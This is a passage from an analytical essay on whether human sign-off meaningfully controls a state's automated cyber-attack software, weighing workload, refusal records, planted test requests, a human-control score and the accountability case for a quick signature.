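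| Record of refusals | Counts of requests that the officer refused, changed or sent back | Published totals, if an independent body vouches for them |
| Results of test requests | Deliberately faulty proposals mixed in with real ones | The results, if outsiders wrote and ran the tests |

Workload is the easiest part of the first row to check. Two officers on an eight-hour shift have 960 minutes in total, which allows 32 minutes per request if they receive 30 requests and one minute if they receive 960. A could publish the average number of requests per officer in broad bands, such as "fewer than 50 a night", without revealing much about its operations.

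Refusals are harder to interpret. The secret American court that approves intelligence surveillance granted more than 33,000 government requests between 1979 and 2012 and refused 11, which made its review look like a formality. But in 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that the court's questions had led to substantial changes in 24.4 per cent of requests over three months that year. A should therefore count changed and withdrawn requests as well as refusals. A could still inflate its count of refusals by having its software make absurd proposals for officers to reject.

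Test requests can distinguish between the two officers with identical approval rates. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of ordinary bags to check whether screeners notice. If A's system mixed 20 faulty proposals in with the real ones, the careful officer would catch about 18. The officer who refuses 7 per cent at random would catch one or two, and would catch five or more only about once in a hundred such trials. A would have to make sure that the system cancelled a test proposal even when the officer approved it. The two investigators whom A and C chose for incident reviews could write the proposals without learning anything about real operations. The results would describe the officers' habits, so an officer who is careful on average may still have been half asleep at 02:05.

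The human-control score that Nayak and colleagues applied to past operations measures some of the same things. It gives 30 per cent of the weight to whether the operator can stop the system, 25 per cent each to understanding the system and predicting its targets, and 10 per cent each to the time for intervention and later audit. To get full marks for prediction, the state must be able to list the possible targets in advance. The minister's rule about substations would not meet this requirement. The pass mark rises with the probability that the target is civilian, from 0.875 at 85 per cent to 0.98 at 100 per cent.

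The total can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks elsewhere and only 0.6 for stopping scores 0.88, just above the lower pass mark, although the benchmark behind that mark requires about 0.93 for stopping. Nayak and colleagues therefore recommend checking each part separately. Their definition is a bigger difficulty for A's pledge. It excludes any system in which a person authorises each action against each target in real time, so the measure would not cover a desk that approved everything in two seconds.

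### The case for a quick signature

A defender of the pledge can accept all of this and still want the signature, on the view that approval mainly establishes who is accountable for the action, and that a hasty approver is as accountable as a careful one. Bode traces the legal basis of human control to accountability. C wants someone to blame and A's parliament wants someone to question, and neither needs to know how long the officer thought.

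Requiring approval, even a quick one, also limits the scale of a malfunction. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each request can approve at most 180 an hour. Software that needs no approval could wipe thousands of servers in an hour before anyone in A noticed the fault. This protection disappears if A lets the officer approve requests in batches.

Responsibility may also improve the judgement. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, participants working with an automated aid made fewer automation bias errors than others if they were held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy. Officer 17 is more likely to read the request properly if they expect to explain the decision to a commission.

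The argument is weaker for B, which is supposed to be able to infer from an approval that A meant the action. If the software picked the wrong servers and the officer approved the request without checking it, B would see a human approval for an attack that nobody in A had really chosen. B might then respond more harshly than it would to an admitted malfunction.

It can also put responsibility in the wrong place. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's bodywork absorbs a collision. A duty officer with 900 requests a night fits the description. The people who set the staffing, chose what the screen shows and decided how much time the software allows have more influence over the outcome, but the approval record does not name them. A could record responsibility for those decisions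 by having a named minister sign for the design of the desk each year, including the number of requests one officer may handle in a night.
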